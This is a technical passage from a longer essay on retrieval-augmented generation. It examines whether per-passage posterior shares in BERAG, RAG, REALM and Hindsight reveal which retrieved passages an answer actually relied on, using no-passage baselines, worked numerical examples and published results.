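If the weights identify sources, they should favour the passages that annotators marked as containing the answer. Chen and colleagues first tested this by reordering the retriever's top 50 passages according to the document prior. The labelled passage then came first for 59.7% of E-VQA questions, up from 39.5%, and for 51.2% of Infoseek questions, up from 13.1%. These are large gains for a model that had learned mostly from questions and answers. They show that BERAG can recognise a relevant passage, but not whether its answer depends on that passage, because the prior is computed before the model writes any of the answer.

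Training the prior directly on evidence labels improved the reordering a little further, to 60.6% and 52.6%, but slightly lowered answer quality. Apparently, the weights that best match the annotators' labels differ slightly from those that best help the model answer.

The highest figure is for SlideVQA, a dataset in which each question comes with a 20-slide presentation. BERAG treats each slide as a passage, and its weights identified the marked evidence for 90.4% of questions, compared with 75.0% for the best earlier system in the comparison and 97.7% for people. BERAG's answers matched the reference answer exactly 69.6% of the time, against 63.2% for the best earlier system.

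For SlideVQA, however, Chen and colleagues added a training term that raises the scores of marked slides and lowers those of the others. The 90.4% therefore largely reflects how well the model learned to reproduce the annotators' choices, and should not be credited to marginalising alone. In one worked example, they count the selection as a success because the prior had covered both marked slides, again before the first word of the answer was generated.

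Even perfect agreement between the weights and the labels would not show that the answers rely on the highly weighted slides. The labels mark slides that a person judged to contain the evidence, so agreement shows that the weights track relevance, or at best support. A model that had memorised the answer could still put a high weight on the slide that confirms it. Relevance and reliance can differ widely in practice. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) compared how strongly generators drew on each passage with the retriever's scores, and found that generators often ignored the top-ranked passage or drew mainly on one that the retriever had rated lower. Such mismatches could affect more than 70% of queries. BERAG is less exposed to this problem because the generator itself supplies the prior, but an experiment that alters the highly weighted passages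 would still be needed to show that the answers rely on them.

### What pruning tests

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment that removed passages. At each step, Top-P pruning keeps only the smallest set of passages whose current weights add up to more than a threshold (0.99 when K is 50). The E-VQA score fell slightly, from 72.3 to 72.1, and the Infoseek score rose from 42.4 to 42.9. The time per token fell from 19.5 to 14.4 milliseconds on E-VQA and from 35.7 to 17.2 on Infoseek.

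They regard the steady scores as indirect confirmation that the learned weights are good. But most of this steadiness follows from how the next-token probabilities are calculated. They are a weighted average over the passages, and the dropped passages together have less than 1% of the weight. Removing those passages can therefore change the probability of any token at that step by no more than one percentage point, even if the weights have nothing to do with relevance.

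The time saved is more informative. If the 50 passages were weighted equally, each would have 2% of the weight, and pruning would drop none of them at the first step. The large savings therefore show that BERAG concentrates its weight on few passages, and it still scores highly. A more demanding test would be to drop the passage with the highest weight and see whether the answer changes, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

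### An empty passage for failed retrieval

Lewis and colleagues added an empty document to the list for questions with no useful passage, and tested three ways of scoring it. None improved performance, so they left it out. They noticed that on one dataset the retriever had learned to return a particular set of passages for questions that retrieval was unlikely to help. Those passages seem to have served the same purpose as an empty document, but a reader who saw their shares would have mistaken them for sources.

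Chen and colleagues brought back the empty passage and trained a version of BERAG to use it. They replaced the correct passage with an empty one in half of the training examples, and used labels to teach the model to give the empty passage a high weight in those cases. When the empty passage has the largest posterior share, the system reports that retrieval has failed.

With one retrieved passage per question, this signal was right 93.2% of the time on Infoseek. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge whether the passage was sufficient, was right 77.3% of the time. However, retrieval failed so often in this test that always reporting failure would have been right 86.9% of the time.

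The result with five passages is better evidence, although the accuracy is lower, at 83.3%. Chen and colleagues say that always reporting failure would score 51.0% here. Their own figures imply 63.4%, since the retriever found the right passage in its top five for 36.6% of questions. Either way, using the empty passage is more accurate by about 20 points or more.

This improves on shares that can only divide the credit among retrieved passages, because it gives a reader some warning that none of them may be the source. But Chen and colleagues trained and scored the signal on whether the labelled passage was in the list. The model might retrieve the right passage and still answer from memory, and the signal would then be correct, by their definition, if it indicated that retrieval had succeeded.

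### Finding the cause of an error

The shares may be most useful for finding out why an answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues plotted how the weights changed during several SlideQA answers. One question asked how many sponsors a presentation listed, and BERAG answered three instead of five. Nearly all the weight was on the correct slide, so they conclude that the model found the evidence and probably miscounted the logos. Another question asked which company ranked first in research spending. The weight was again on the correct slide, and the model had probably read the index numbers on the left as ranks instead of using the scores on the right.

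Part of this diagnosis follows directly from how marginalising works. If the other 19 slides together have almost no share, their runs added almost nothing to the probability of the wrong answer, and a developer can stop looking there. A concatenated system offers no comparable way to rule slides out without further runs. The rest of the diagnosis is inference, because a high share shows that the answer's probability came through the run that included the sponsors slide, but the generator could also have used what it learned in training during that run. Miscounting is a plausible explanation because a number of sponsors is hard to guess from memory. Adding a logo to the slide and asking again would have tested this explanation.

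Among the correct answers, the speed at which the weights settled varied more. For a question about what follows a step labelled "SUM" in a diagram, the weight moved fully to the correct slide only towards the end of the answer. For a question about the death rate from "brain attack", annotators had marked two slides, one giving the figure and one explaining the term. The weights did not clearly favour any slide at first, then shifted towards the one with the figure. An interface showing only the final weights would have given the reader little sign that the explanatory slide mattered.

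### Per-passage systems without special training

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models need training before BERAG gives useful answers, partly because the network that scores the passages starts out untrained. The need for training still counts against the idea that the formula itself makes answers traceable. The sum splits exactly by passage for any generator and any weights, including useless ones, so BERAG's shares are worth reading because of what the model learned.

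Other recent systems run existing models on each passage without retraining them, and their results depend heavily on how the runs are weighted. Qiu and colleagues compared several weighting schemes with ordinary concatenation on four language models and four question sets. Weighting the runs by retrieval score, as *REPLUG* does, averaged 1.3 to 1.6 points worse than concatenation on three of the models and 1.0 point better on the fourth. Equal weights did worse than concatenation on all four models. At each token, their own scheme gives more weight to runs in which the generator is more certain of what comes next. It averaged 1.0 to 4.3 points better than concatenation.

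Those weights would be hard to present as a guide to sources, since a generator can be certain because it has memorised the answer. The scheme also averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities from the different runs. A single run that gives a token almost no probability can then push the combined probability close to zero, and the result no longer splits into one additive part per passage. Qiu and colleagues report that adding the probabilities worked about as well, so their system could probably recover the exact split with little loss in performance.

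Kim, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering*, depart further from the sum. They combine the generator's raw scores for each token before converting them to probabilities, with weights from 4 for the best passage to −1 for the worst. A negative weight pushes the answer away from what the generator would produce from an irrelevant passage. With one of their models, leaving out the negatively weighted passages lowered the E-VQA score from 39.5 to 38.8. An irrelevant passage can therefore help determine the answer by counting against competing answers, and that contribution can't be expressed as a fraction of the answer's probability.

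The weighted sum is still in use. Hu and colleagues weight each document's next-token probabilities by its relevance, add them up, and allow the weights to change from one token to the next.

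## When the model already knew the answer

A per-passage sum divides all of an answer's probability among the retrieved passages and has no term for what the generator learned in training. This is the main objection to treating posterior shares as a guide to sources.

### Credit for a memorised date

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the retriever returns three passages about the tower's repainting, lifts and restaurants, with retrieval weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. None of them mentions the opening. The generator has memorised the date, so it gives "1889" a probability of 0.9 whichever passage is in its input.

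Write c for this constant likelihood. Because the weights sum to 1, the answer's total probability is also c:

p(y|x) = Σ w(z) × c = c

Each passage's posterior share is then its retrieval weight:

r(z) = w(z) × c / c = w(z)

The three terms are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which add up to 0.9, so the repainting passage gets 60% of the credit for a date it does not contain. An interface that displayed these shares would just be showing the retriever's scores.

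The likelihoods do not have to match exactly for this to happen. If they were 0.88, 0.92 and 0.90, the shares would be 59%, 31% and 10%. A passage can also get a large share of an answer it made less likely. Suppose the repainting passage lists so many other years that the probability of "1889" drops to 0.5 in that run and stays at 0.9 in the other two. The total falls to 0.66, but the repainting passage still gets 45% of it, because a share can't be negative.

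### Comparing the share with the weight

The best reply to the objection is that a share means little until a reader compares it with the passage's retrieval weight. Suppose the system drops passage z and rescales the other weights so that they sum to 1 again. The remaining terms add up to p(y|x) × (1 − r(z)), and the rescaling divides them by 1 − w(z):

p(y|x) without z = p(y|x) × (1 − r(z)) / (1 − w(z))

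Removing the passage therefore lowers the answer's probability only if the passage's share is larger than its weight. If the share is smaller, removal raises the probability, and if the two are equal, the probability stays the same. In the Eiffel Tower case they are equal for all three passages, so removing the repainting passage leaves the probability of "1889" at 0.9. The 60% share was misleading, but comparing share with weight gives the right result without running the generator again.

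The formula gives these figures for the bridge question, where the newspaper report (B) was the only passage that favoured "1932":

| Passage removed | Weight | Share for "1932" | Multiplier | New probability of "1932" | New probability of "1930" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| A (construction) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.063 |
| B (opening) | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.464 | 0.186 | 0.443 |
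| C (engineer) | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1.083 | 0.433 | 0.35 |

Without B, the probability of "1932" falls from 0.40 to 0.186 and the system answers "1930" instead, so it relied on B in both senses. A, the construction history, contributes 0.12 of the 0.40 for "1932", a 30% share, yet removing A raises the probability of "1932" to 0.70. A's 0.12 was necessary for "1932" to win only because A also added 0.30 to "1930".

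The multiplier is a safer guide than the gap between share and weight. If a passage has a weight of 0.98, its share can be at most 0.02 higher. With a share of 0.999, the gap is only 0.019, but the multiplier is 0.001 / 0.02, or 0.05, so removing the passage would cut the answer's probability by 95%.

The same comparison governs how such systems learn. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) worked out how a training step changes each passage's retrieval score in *REALM*, an earlier system that also sums over retrieved passages. The change is proportional to w(z) × [l(z)/p(y|x) − 1], which is the passage's share minus its weight. If "1932" is the correct answer, the step raises B's score by 0.375 units and lowers A's by 0.3 and C's by 0.075. Training favours the passages whose removal would make the correct answer less probable. As with BERAG, the system learns nothing about retrieval from a question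 that the generator answers from memory whatever it reads.

Guu and colleagues warn that an untrained retriever can return unrelated documents, which teaches the model to ignore what is retrieved. The retriever then gets no useful signal from which to improve. To avoid this, they first trained the retriever on a simpler task, finding the document that a given sentence came from. REALM's main training task was to fill in blanks in sentences, and they put the blanks over names and dates, which are harder for a model to guess from the rest of the sentence.

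The removal formula is limited in practice because it assumes that the system continues with one passage fewer. If someone deletes a document from a real collection, the retriever replaces it with the next-best passage. Suppose the replacement for B scores as high as C and also reports the opening, giving "1932" a likelihood of 0.9. The probability of "1932" is then 0.275 instead of 0.186. This probability cannot be calculated from the original sum, which contains neither the new passage's score nor its likelihood.

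### The no-passage baseline

A more serious limit is that share and weight are also equal when every passage contains the answer. A different set of passages for the bridge question might all state that the bridge opened in 1932. Even if the generator had no training data about the bridge, it could then give "1932" a probability of 0.9 in each run.

| | Eiffel Tower: date memorised | Bridge: every passage gives the date |
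|---|---|---|
| Retrieval weights | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Per-passage likelihoods | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Posterior shares | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Effect of removing any one passage | None | None |
| Probability with no passage | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Only the last row differs. Since the weights and likelihoods are identical, no calculation based on them can distinguish memory from agreement among the passages. The generator has to run once more, on the question alone, to give the no-passage baseline, b. With 50 passages, this means 51 runs instead of 50.

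The baseline also allows a more informative split of the same total:

p(y|x) = b + Σ w(z) × [l(z) − b]

The first term is the probability the generator would give the answer without any retrieved passage, and each other term is the amount one passage adds or subtracts. For the Eiffel Tower, the baseline contributes 0.9 and every passage contributes zero. For the bridge with three agreeing passages, the baseline contributes 0.05 and the passages contribute 0.51, 0.255 and 0.085. The repainting passage that lowered "1889" to 0.5 would now get −0.24 instead of a 45% share.

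An example from Guu and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. The word "Fermat" was blanked out of a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. Without a passage, BERT gave the missing word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM gave it a probability of 1.0 with a passage about 257 being a Fermat prime, and 0.129 after summing over eight candidate passages. That passage's retrieval weight can't have been more than 0.129, so a reader who looked only at weights would have badly underrated it. Memory is unlikely to explain the gap between BERT and REALM, although BERT is an imperfect baseline because REALM's own model had further training.

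*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) uses the difference between the two probabilities, l(z) − b, to train a component that reorders retrieved documents. It adjusts both probabilities to reduce the penalty for long answers and give extra weight to the first tokens. It measured the difference on 110,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, using Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The document raised the correct answer's probability by more than 0.5 in about 70,000 question-document pairs, lowered it by more than 0.2 in 150,000, and changed it by less than 0.05 in 1.2 million.

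*InfoGain-RAG* points out that a difference near zero can mean either that the document was useless or that the model already knew the answer. The baseline distinguishes these cases because it is low in the first and high in the second. The harmful documents outnumbered the very helpful ones by two to one, and in a per-passage sum each would still have received a positive posterior share.

### What counts as having no passage

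A no-passage baseline can understate what a generator knows. If the generator always had a passage in its input during training, it may do badly without one for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as writing its answer in a different form. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with xRAG, which compresses a passage into a single vector before the language model reads it. The researchers asked it 11,313 TriviaQA questions with no passage, with a passage retrieved for another question, and with the passage retrieved for the question itself.

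| xRAG's input | F1 (word overlap with an accepted answer) | Output contains an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 19.38 | 57.01% |
| Another question's passage | 24.78 | 56.45% |
| The question's own passage | 29.88 | 65.73% |

Giving the model a passage retrieved for a different question improved F1 over no passage by about half as much as giving it a passage retrieved for the question itself. But the unrelated passage did not clearly change how often the output contained an accepted answer. F1 penalises extra words, so unrelated passages probably raised it more by shortening answers than by making them correct. On another dataset, WebQuestions, however, unrelated passages also raised the share of outputs containing an accepted answer, by about four points.

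This affects l(z) − b, because the likelihood of an exact string depends on its wording as well as on what the generator has learned. A generator may have learned the date and still give the string "1889" a low probability if, without a passage, it tends to begin with "The tower opened in". The baseline b would then understate what the generator had learned, and every passage would seem to have helped.

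*IG-Search* (2026), a method for training models that search as they reason, uses unrelated text as its baseline. It compares the correct answer's probability given the retrieved documents with its average probability given documents from other questions in the same training batch. This keeps the input's form and typical length the same, though an unrelated document can distract the model and lower the baseline. Running both baselines takes little compute, and beating only the empty baseline does not show that a passage contributed any information.

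Even a good baseline measures only the effect of removing a passage. If b and l(z) are both 0.9, the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Editing the passage might still change the answer, since a generator that can produce the right date on its own may still repeat a false one from the passage.

### Memory in the original system

Lewis and colleagues did not report no-passage baselines for individual answers, but several of their results indicate how much their system relied on memory. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A system that can only copy text from passages would have scored zero on these questions. For each of those correct answers, the posterior shares would still have summed to 1 over passages that did not contain the answer.

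Some of the 11.8% may not come from memory. As Lewis and colleagues point out, a passage can hold clues to an answer without stating it, as the World's Fair passage did for "1889". The figure also excludes questions for which a passage did contain the answer, though memory might have been enough for those too.

Some of what the model had memorised came from the question sets. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions and found that 32.5% had a near-duplicate in the training data. For example, the test set includes "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set includes "who does max voice in a goofy movie". They then compared RAG with a version of BART they had trained to answer without passages.

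| Natural Questions, exact matches | RAG | BART without passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question repeated from training | 70.7% | 67.6% | 3.1 |
| New question, answer seen in training | 34.9% | 10.2% | 24.7 |
| New question, new answer | 24.8% | 0.8% | 24.0 |

This comparison is close to a no-passage baseline for whole groups of questions. On the repeated questions, passages added only about three points, so a source list drawn from the shares would mostly have named passages the model didn't need. Passages accounted for about 70% of RAG's score on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and for nearly all of it when the answers were new too. The comparison is imperfect, because BART had to memorise answers during training, while RAG's generator had less need to because it could read passages. The results also depend on how much a model can memorise. T5-11B, which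 has 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 77.2% on the repeated questions, higher than RAG, and 9.4% on the entirely new ones.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Wikipedia swap. Lewis and colleagues asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 posts whose holders had changed. The full results also cover the 2018 leaders.

| | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
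|---|---|---|
| With the 2016 Wikipedia | 70% | 4% |
| With the 2018 Wikipedia | 12% | 68% |

The generator stayed the same, so changing the collection must have changed the answers. The first column falls from 70% to 12%, so at least 58% of the answers changed. The system therefore relied on the collection in the full sense, and its answers did not come mostly from the generator's memory. The 12% and 4% don't measure memory alone, because a 2018 article may still name a former president, and a 2016 article may mention a future one.

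But the swap replaced every retrieved passage at once, along with its retrieval weight. It shows that the answers depended on the collection, but not which passages each answer depended on. A system whose shares always pointed to the wrong passage would have produced the same table. The test also used only questions on which the two Wikipedia collections disagreed. Where they agree, as on a question about the Eiffel Tower, swapping them would not change the answer, whether the generator had read it or remembered it.

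The 11.8% and the swap results are compatible. The generator apparently relied on memory when the passages contained no answer, and usually followed the passages when they contained a changed one. This is a problem for a reader with a single answer, because the shares look equally authoritative in both cases.

### An empty passage in the list

One way to build the baseline into the sum is to add an empty passage to the list, as Guu and colleagues did in REALM. This "null document" was one of the eight candidates in each sum during training, and they intended it as "a consistent sink" for credit when retrieval was unnecessary.

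In RAG, Lewis and colleagues tried three ways of scoring an empty passage. In one version, the system learned a vector for the empty passage and compared it with the question's vector in the usual way. In another, it learned a single fixed score for all questions. In the third, a neural network predicted the score. They dropped the empty passage, which was reasonable on grounds of accuracy but left the question of sources open.

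They also thought an empty passage might be unnecessary, because on Open MS-MARCO, a set of search questions, the retriever already fetched a fixed set of documents for questions that retrieval was unlikely to help with. These documents are a poor substitute for an empty passage when tracing an answer to its sources. A developer could spot them because they turn up for unrelated questions, but someone reading a single answer could not.

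An empty passage would not have fixed the shares by itself. If it had a weight of 0.1 in the Eiffel Tower example, the other weights would scale down to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. All four likelihoods are 0.9, so the empty passage would get a 10% share and the repainting passage would still get 54%. Training would not correct this, because the push on each score is the share minus the weight, which is again zero. The empty passage gains weight only on questions where the model does better with no passage than with the average passage. Chen and colleagues used labels to teach BERAG when to favour its empty passage. Whatever share the empty passage receives, it is useful because the answer's likelihood under it is the baseline b.

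Recent systems compute something similar to improve accuracy. Qiu and colleagues merge the per-passage runs, then favour tokens that are more likely in the merged result than in a run with no passage. This measures the passages' combined contribution, but not the contribution of each one. Because the model's final layer can be overconfident, Qiu and colleagues take the no-passage probabilities from whichever of the later layers is least certain. The comparison is therefore not with what the model would have answered without passages.

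Corallo and Papotti make the comparison for each passage separately. Their system scores a possible next token in passage k's run as

(1 + β) × s(k) − β × s(0) + 2.5 × log(relevance of k)

where s(k) and s(0) are the generator's raw scores for that token with passage k and with no passage, and β sets the strength of the contrast. The highest score across all the passages decides the token. How much the contrast helped depended on the model. Without it, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 85% to 70% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 81% to 80% with a Mistral model.

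Naming the winning passage as the source of each token would repeat the original error. If the generator has memorised the answer, s(k) equals s(0) for every passage, so the contrast cancels out and only the relevance term differs between runs. The most relevant passage is then credited with every token, just as the top-ranked passage got 60% of the credit for "1889". Comparing s(k) with s(0) would reveal the mistake, and the system already computes both at every step.

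## Whether retrieval scores measure usefulness to the answer

Every posterior share includes a retrieval weight, which the retriever sets before the generator writes anything. The no-passage baseline shows what the generator already knew but does not correct the weights. A weight helps trace an answer only if the passages that best match the question also make the answer likely, and if the weight's size is meaningful as well as its rank.

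### The effect of scale

Suppose someone asks when a museum moved to its present building. Passage D, a general history of the museum, has a retrieval weight of 0.9, but the generator gives the correct year a probability of only 0.1 when it reads D. Passage E, a short notice about the move, has a weight of 0.1, and the generator gives the correct year a probability of 0.8 when it reads E. Multiplying weight by probability, D contributes 0.09 to the sum and E contributes 0.08, so D gets the larger share even though E is much more useful for answering the question.

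Now suppose a developer halves every retrieval score before the softmax. The ranking stays the same, and so do the passages and the generator.

| | Weight of D | Weight of E | Probability of the year | Share of D | Share of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Halved scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

An interface that named the passage with the largest share would now name E instead of D. The softmax turns gaps between scores into ratios between weights, so halving the scores replaces each ratio with its square root. For example, 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. Rescaling the scores can also change the answer. Doubling them in the bridge example would move the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and "1930" would beat "1932" by 0.40 to 0.33.

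Comparing a passage's share with its weight is less sensitive to the scale of the scores. E's share is 4.7 times its weight with the original scores and 2.9 times with the halved ones, so E made the year more likely in both cases. The passage with the highest likelihood can never have a share below its weight, because its likelihood can't be below the average. But with three or more passages, a change of scale can move a passage with an intermediate likelihood from one side of the average to the other.

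Multiplying every retrieval score by the same positive number leaves the order of the passages unchanged, so ranking gives developers no reason to prefer one scale over another. Training does give the scale some meaning. In *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021) trained a retriever to pick the right passage for a question from all the passages in a training batch, most of which belonged to other questions. A weight of 0.9 is therefore an estimate of how likely a passage is to be the right one among mostly unrelated text. The top K passages for a single question are much more alike, so the same scale may not suit them.

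In early experiments with unscaled scores, Sachan and colleagues found that most of the weight fell on the top one or two passages. They then divided every score by the square root of the vector length, which is about 27.7 for vectors of 768 numbers. This spread the weight more evenly and improved both retrieval and answers. They also tried divisors from a quarter to four times that size. With divisors from half to four times that size, average retrieval accuracy on Natural Questions stayed between 72.9% and 73.2%. A retriever can partly offset a larger divisor by learning larger scores, so the weights may have varied less than the divisors did. Even so, retrieval accuracy was almost no help in choosing the right scale within that range.

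### What the top-K cut-off leaves out

A passage outside the top K gets no weight, whatever it contains. The softmax makes the retrieved passages' weights sum to 1, which redistributes the excluded passage's probability among them. Guu and colleagues consider the cut-off reasonable if most documents have a probability near zero, but whether they do also depends on the scale of the retrieval scores.

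Suppose that five retrieved passages all score 80 and the other 21 million passages in the collection all score 60. A softmax over the whole collection would give the 21 million a combined probability of less than 1%. If a developer halves the scores, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and the 21 million get more than 99%. In both cases the system retrieves the same five passages and gives each a weight of 0.2, so you cannot tell from the weights whether the cut-off discarded less than 1% of the probability or more than 99%.

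Sachan and colleagues found that a per-passage system sometimes answered less accurately when it retrieved more passages, whereas RAG-Sequence's accuracy on Natural Questions kept rising as it retrieved more. The flatter weights in Sachan and colleagues' system may have given irrelevant passages more influence, but neither team tested this.

### How joint training could repair the weights

Training can make the weights reflect usefulness, which is a reason to trust them. As in REALM, each training step changes a passage's score in proportion to its share minus its weight, which favours passages that make the correct answer more likely. In the museum example, the step lowers D's score by 0.37 units and raises E's by the same amount. If the scores could move freely, one step of this size would change D's weight to 0.81 and E's to 0.19, giving E a 65% share. Further steps would move almost all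 the weight to E.

Training can also adjust the scale of the scores. An inner product doubles when the question's vector doubles in length, so the network that produces the vector can learn to sharpen or flatten the weights. But training can't adjust each question's scores independently, because the same network is used for every question. Lewis and colleagues also kept the passage vectors fixed and trained only the network that produces the question's vector, so they didn't have to rebuild the index.

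Guu and colleagues provide good evidence that this kind of training improves retrieval. Before their main training, the top five passages contained the correct answer for 13.9% of Natural Questions examples. Afterwards, the figure was 38.5%, although nobody had labelled the useful passages and the model had not yet been trained on the questions themselves.

Retrievers also seem to improve more in training when the generator reads each passage separately than when it reads them together. Sachan and colleagues continued training a well-trained retriever both ways, summing the results across passages in the separate version. When they updated only the question encoder, the accuracy of the top-ranked passage on Natural Questions rose from 48.4% to 54.5% with separate reading and to 51.1% with joint reading. Updating the passage encoder as well raised the separate version to 56.8%. Among the smaller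 models, however, joint reading gave better answers, with 49.2% exact matches against 45.9% for separate reading. A developer may therefore have to choose between the design that trains the better retriever and the one that answers more accurately.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether training the retriever along with the generator helped by comparing three retrievers: a Dense Passage Retriever that continued to train with the generator, the same retriever frozen at its starting point, and BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question. These are the results for RAG-Sequence on the development sets, as percentages of correct answers or labels.

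| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec | FEVER, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| Frozen | 41.2 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | 72.9 |
| Learned | 44.0 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 53.4 | 74.5 |

Learning helped on every dataset, by between 0.8 and 3.7 points. BM25 was far behind on the question sets but best on FEVER, perhaps because FEVER's claims usually name specific people and things, which suits word matching. However, learning changes which passages the system retrieves as well as how much weight each one gets, so better passages could account for the whole gain. The scale of BM25's scores may also have hurt its results, because the scores went into the softmax directly and nothing in the formula makes them suitable for that.

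The FEVER evidence check tests the learned ranking more directly, since training had not shown the system which passages contained the evidence. Lewis and colleagues found that the top passage came from an article marked as evidence in 71% of cases, and that at least one of the top ten did in 90%. In the 19% of cases that make up the difference, the retriever found a marked article but gave the highest weight to a passage from an unmarked one.

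Those figures are encouraging but coarse. They count matches between article titles, and a long article contains many 100-word passages, most of which may be irrelevant to the claim. There is no comparable figure for the frozen retriever, so the check does not show how much of the agreement came from joint training.

### Retrieval collapse

Joint training can also produce answers that don't depend on retrieval. In the story-writing experiments, the retriever returned the same passages for every input and the generator did not use them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this "collapse" may occur because such tasks depend less on specific facts, or because long outputs provide the retriever with less information about which passage helped.

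Further training does not undo a collapse, in which the generator stops using the retrieved passages. Once the passages make no difference to the answer, training no longer changes their scores, so a passage can keep a weight of 0.9 even though it has no effect on the answer.

Milder faults can weaken training too. Guu and colleagues trained both the question encoder and the passage encoder of their retriever, so the stored passage vectors went out of date until the system rebuilt its index, normally about every 500 steps. When they made the rebuilds 30 times rarer, the share of questions with the correct answer in the top five passages fell from 38.5% to 15.1%, barely above its level before training.

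### Two conflicting jobs for the generator

A full collapse is easy to spot, because the same passages keep appearing. *Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab et al., 2021) describes a subtler problem that arises when a question or remark has many good replies. Suppose someone says that they love pasta. One passage is about the hole in bucatini, another about a Sicilian sauce with sardines, and a third about the history of dried pasta. All three could inform a good reply, but the training data contains only one reply, which happens to mention the hole.

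The marginal objective uses the generator's likelihood for that reply in two ways. It trains the retriever to identify the passage the reply came from, so the likelihood should be high for the bucatini passage and low for the others. It also trains the generator to base its reply on whatever relevant passage it reads, by raising the likelihood of the recorded reply under every passage with a substantial share. The generator then learns to mention the hole when given the sardine passage. As it gets better at this, the likelihoods become more alike and the retriever gets less information from them. If the generator instead gives the recorded reply a low probability under the sardine passage, the retriever gets a clear signal, but the generator gets little training in using relevant passages that did not lead to the recorded reply.

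Training updates the generator on each passage in proportion to that passage's share. In the museum example, D has a 53% share, so more than half of the update goes towards producing the year from a passage that barely supports it. Memorising the year may be the easiest way for the generator to do this.

Paranjape and colleagues separate the two functions by adding a second retriever, the guide, which sees both the input and the recorded reply. It is available only during training, since there is no recorded reply when the system is in use. The guide assigns each passage a probability Q(z), and training raises this quantity:

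Σ Q(z) log l(z) − Σ Q(z) log [Q(z) / w(z)]

The first sum trains the generator mainly on passages that fit the reply. The second measures how far the ordinary retriever's weights are from the guide's probabilities, and is large when the retriever gives a low weight to a passage to which the guide gives a high probability. If the guide gave E a probability of 0.9 in the museum example, 90% of the generator's training on that question would use E, compared with 47% under the marginal sum.

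This objective is called the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed the logarithm of p(y|x). The two are equal when Q(z) is the posterior share, so the guide is in effect a learned estimate of that share. The guide can use the reply directly and search the whole collection, whereas the usual calculation of the share depends on the retriever's weights and its top K passages.

A generator trained only on passages selected by the guide would not learn to handle the ordinary retriever's errors. Paranjape and colleagues therefore mixed in passages from the ordinary retriever and increased their share towards the end of training.

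### Results from Hindsight

Paranjape and colleagues measured how closely a generated reply follows the passage the generator had read by calculating the word overlap between the two. Common words and words already in the conversation can account for up to 80% of such overlap, so their metric, Novel-F1, discounts both. They tested the method on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker bases each reply on a sentence from Wikipedia, and on MS MARCO questions with full-sentence answers.

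| | Marginal objective | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia: source passage in top ten | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia: Novel-F1 with top passage | 17.46 | 20.78 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia: best Novel-F1 among top five | 25.39 | 34.24 |
| MS MARCO: source passage in top ten | 53.2% | 54.4% |
| MS MARCO: Novel-F1 with top passage | 25.39 | 26.49 |
| MS MARCO: best Novel-F1 among top five | 39.45 | 40.47 |

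On the conversations, Novel-F1 with the top passage rose by 19%, and the gap widened for lower-ranked passages. The ordinary retriever trained with the marginal objective found the source passage in its top 100 for 55.8% of inputs, while the Hindsight retriever found it in its top five for 58.8%. These results fit the diagnosis that the marginal objective trains the generator to rely less on the retrieved passages.

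The gap on MS MARCO was about one point. Paranjape and colleagues had expected a small gap because they consider the retrieval weight a good indicator of the right passage in question answering, where there is usually one correct answer and the question resembles the passage that contains it. Their criticism therefore only slightly weakens the hopeful view of RAG-Sequence on short factual questions, but it is much more serious for systems that write advice, summaries or conversation.

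Word overlap is also only indirect evidence of reliance. A generator can produce a passage's distinctive words from memory, and it can rely on a passage while paraphrasing it. Overlap with lower-ranked passages is harder to explain by memory, since the generator has to write something different for each one. However, nobody edited a passage to see whether the reply would change to match.

The guide's results show how much a retriever misses by scoring passages before there is an answer. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the guide ranked the source passage first for 72.4% of inputs, compared with 41.1% for the ordinary Hindsight retriever. However, the guide cannot reliably trace finished answers to their sources, because it matches a reply to passages and would find a text that resembles the reply whether or not the generator had used it.

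### Biased training and JSA-RAG

In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that top-K sums and Hindsight's kind of training both lead to biased or unstable training steps. The top-K cut-off can create bias when, for example, three passages could help with a question but the system retrieves only the top two.

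| Passage | Full weight | Likelihood of correct answer | Push on score, all three passages | Push on score, top two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.344 | −0.268 |
| G | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.019 | +0.268 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.363 | None |

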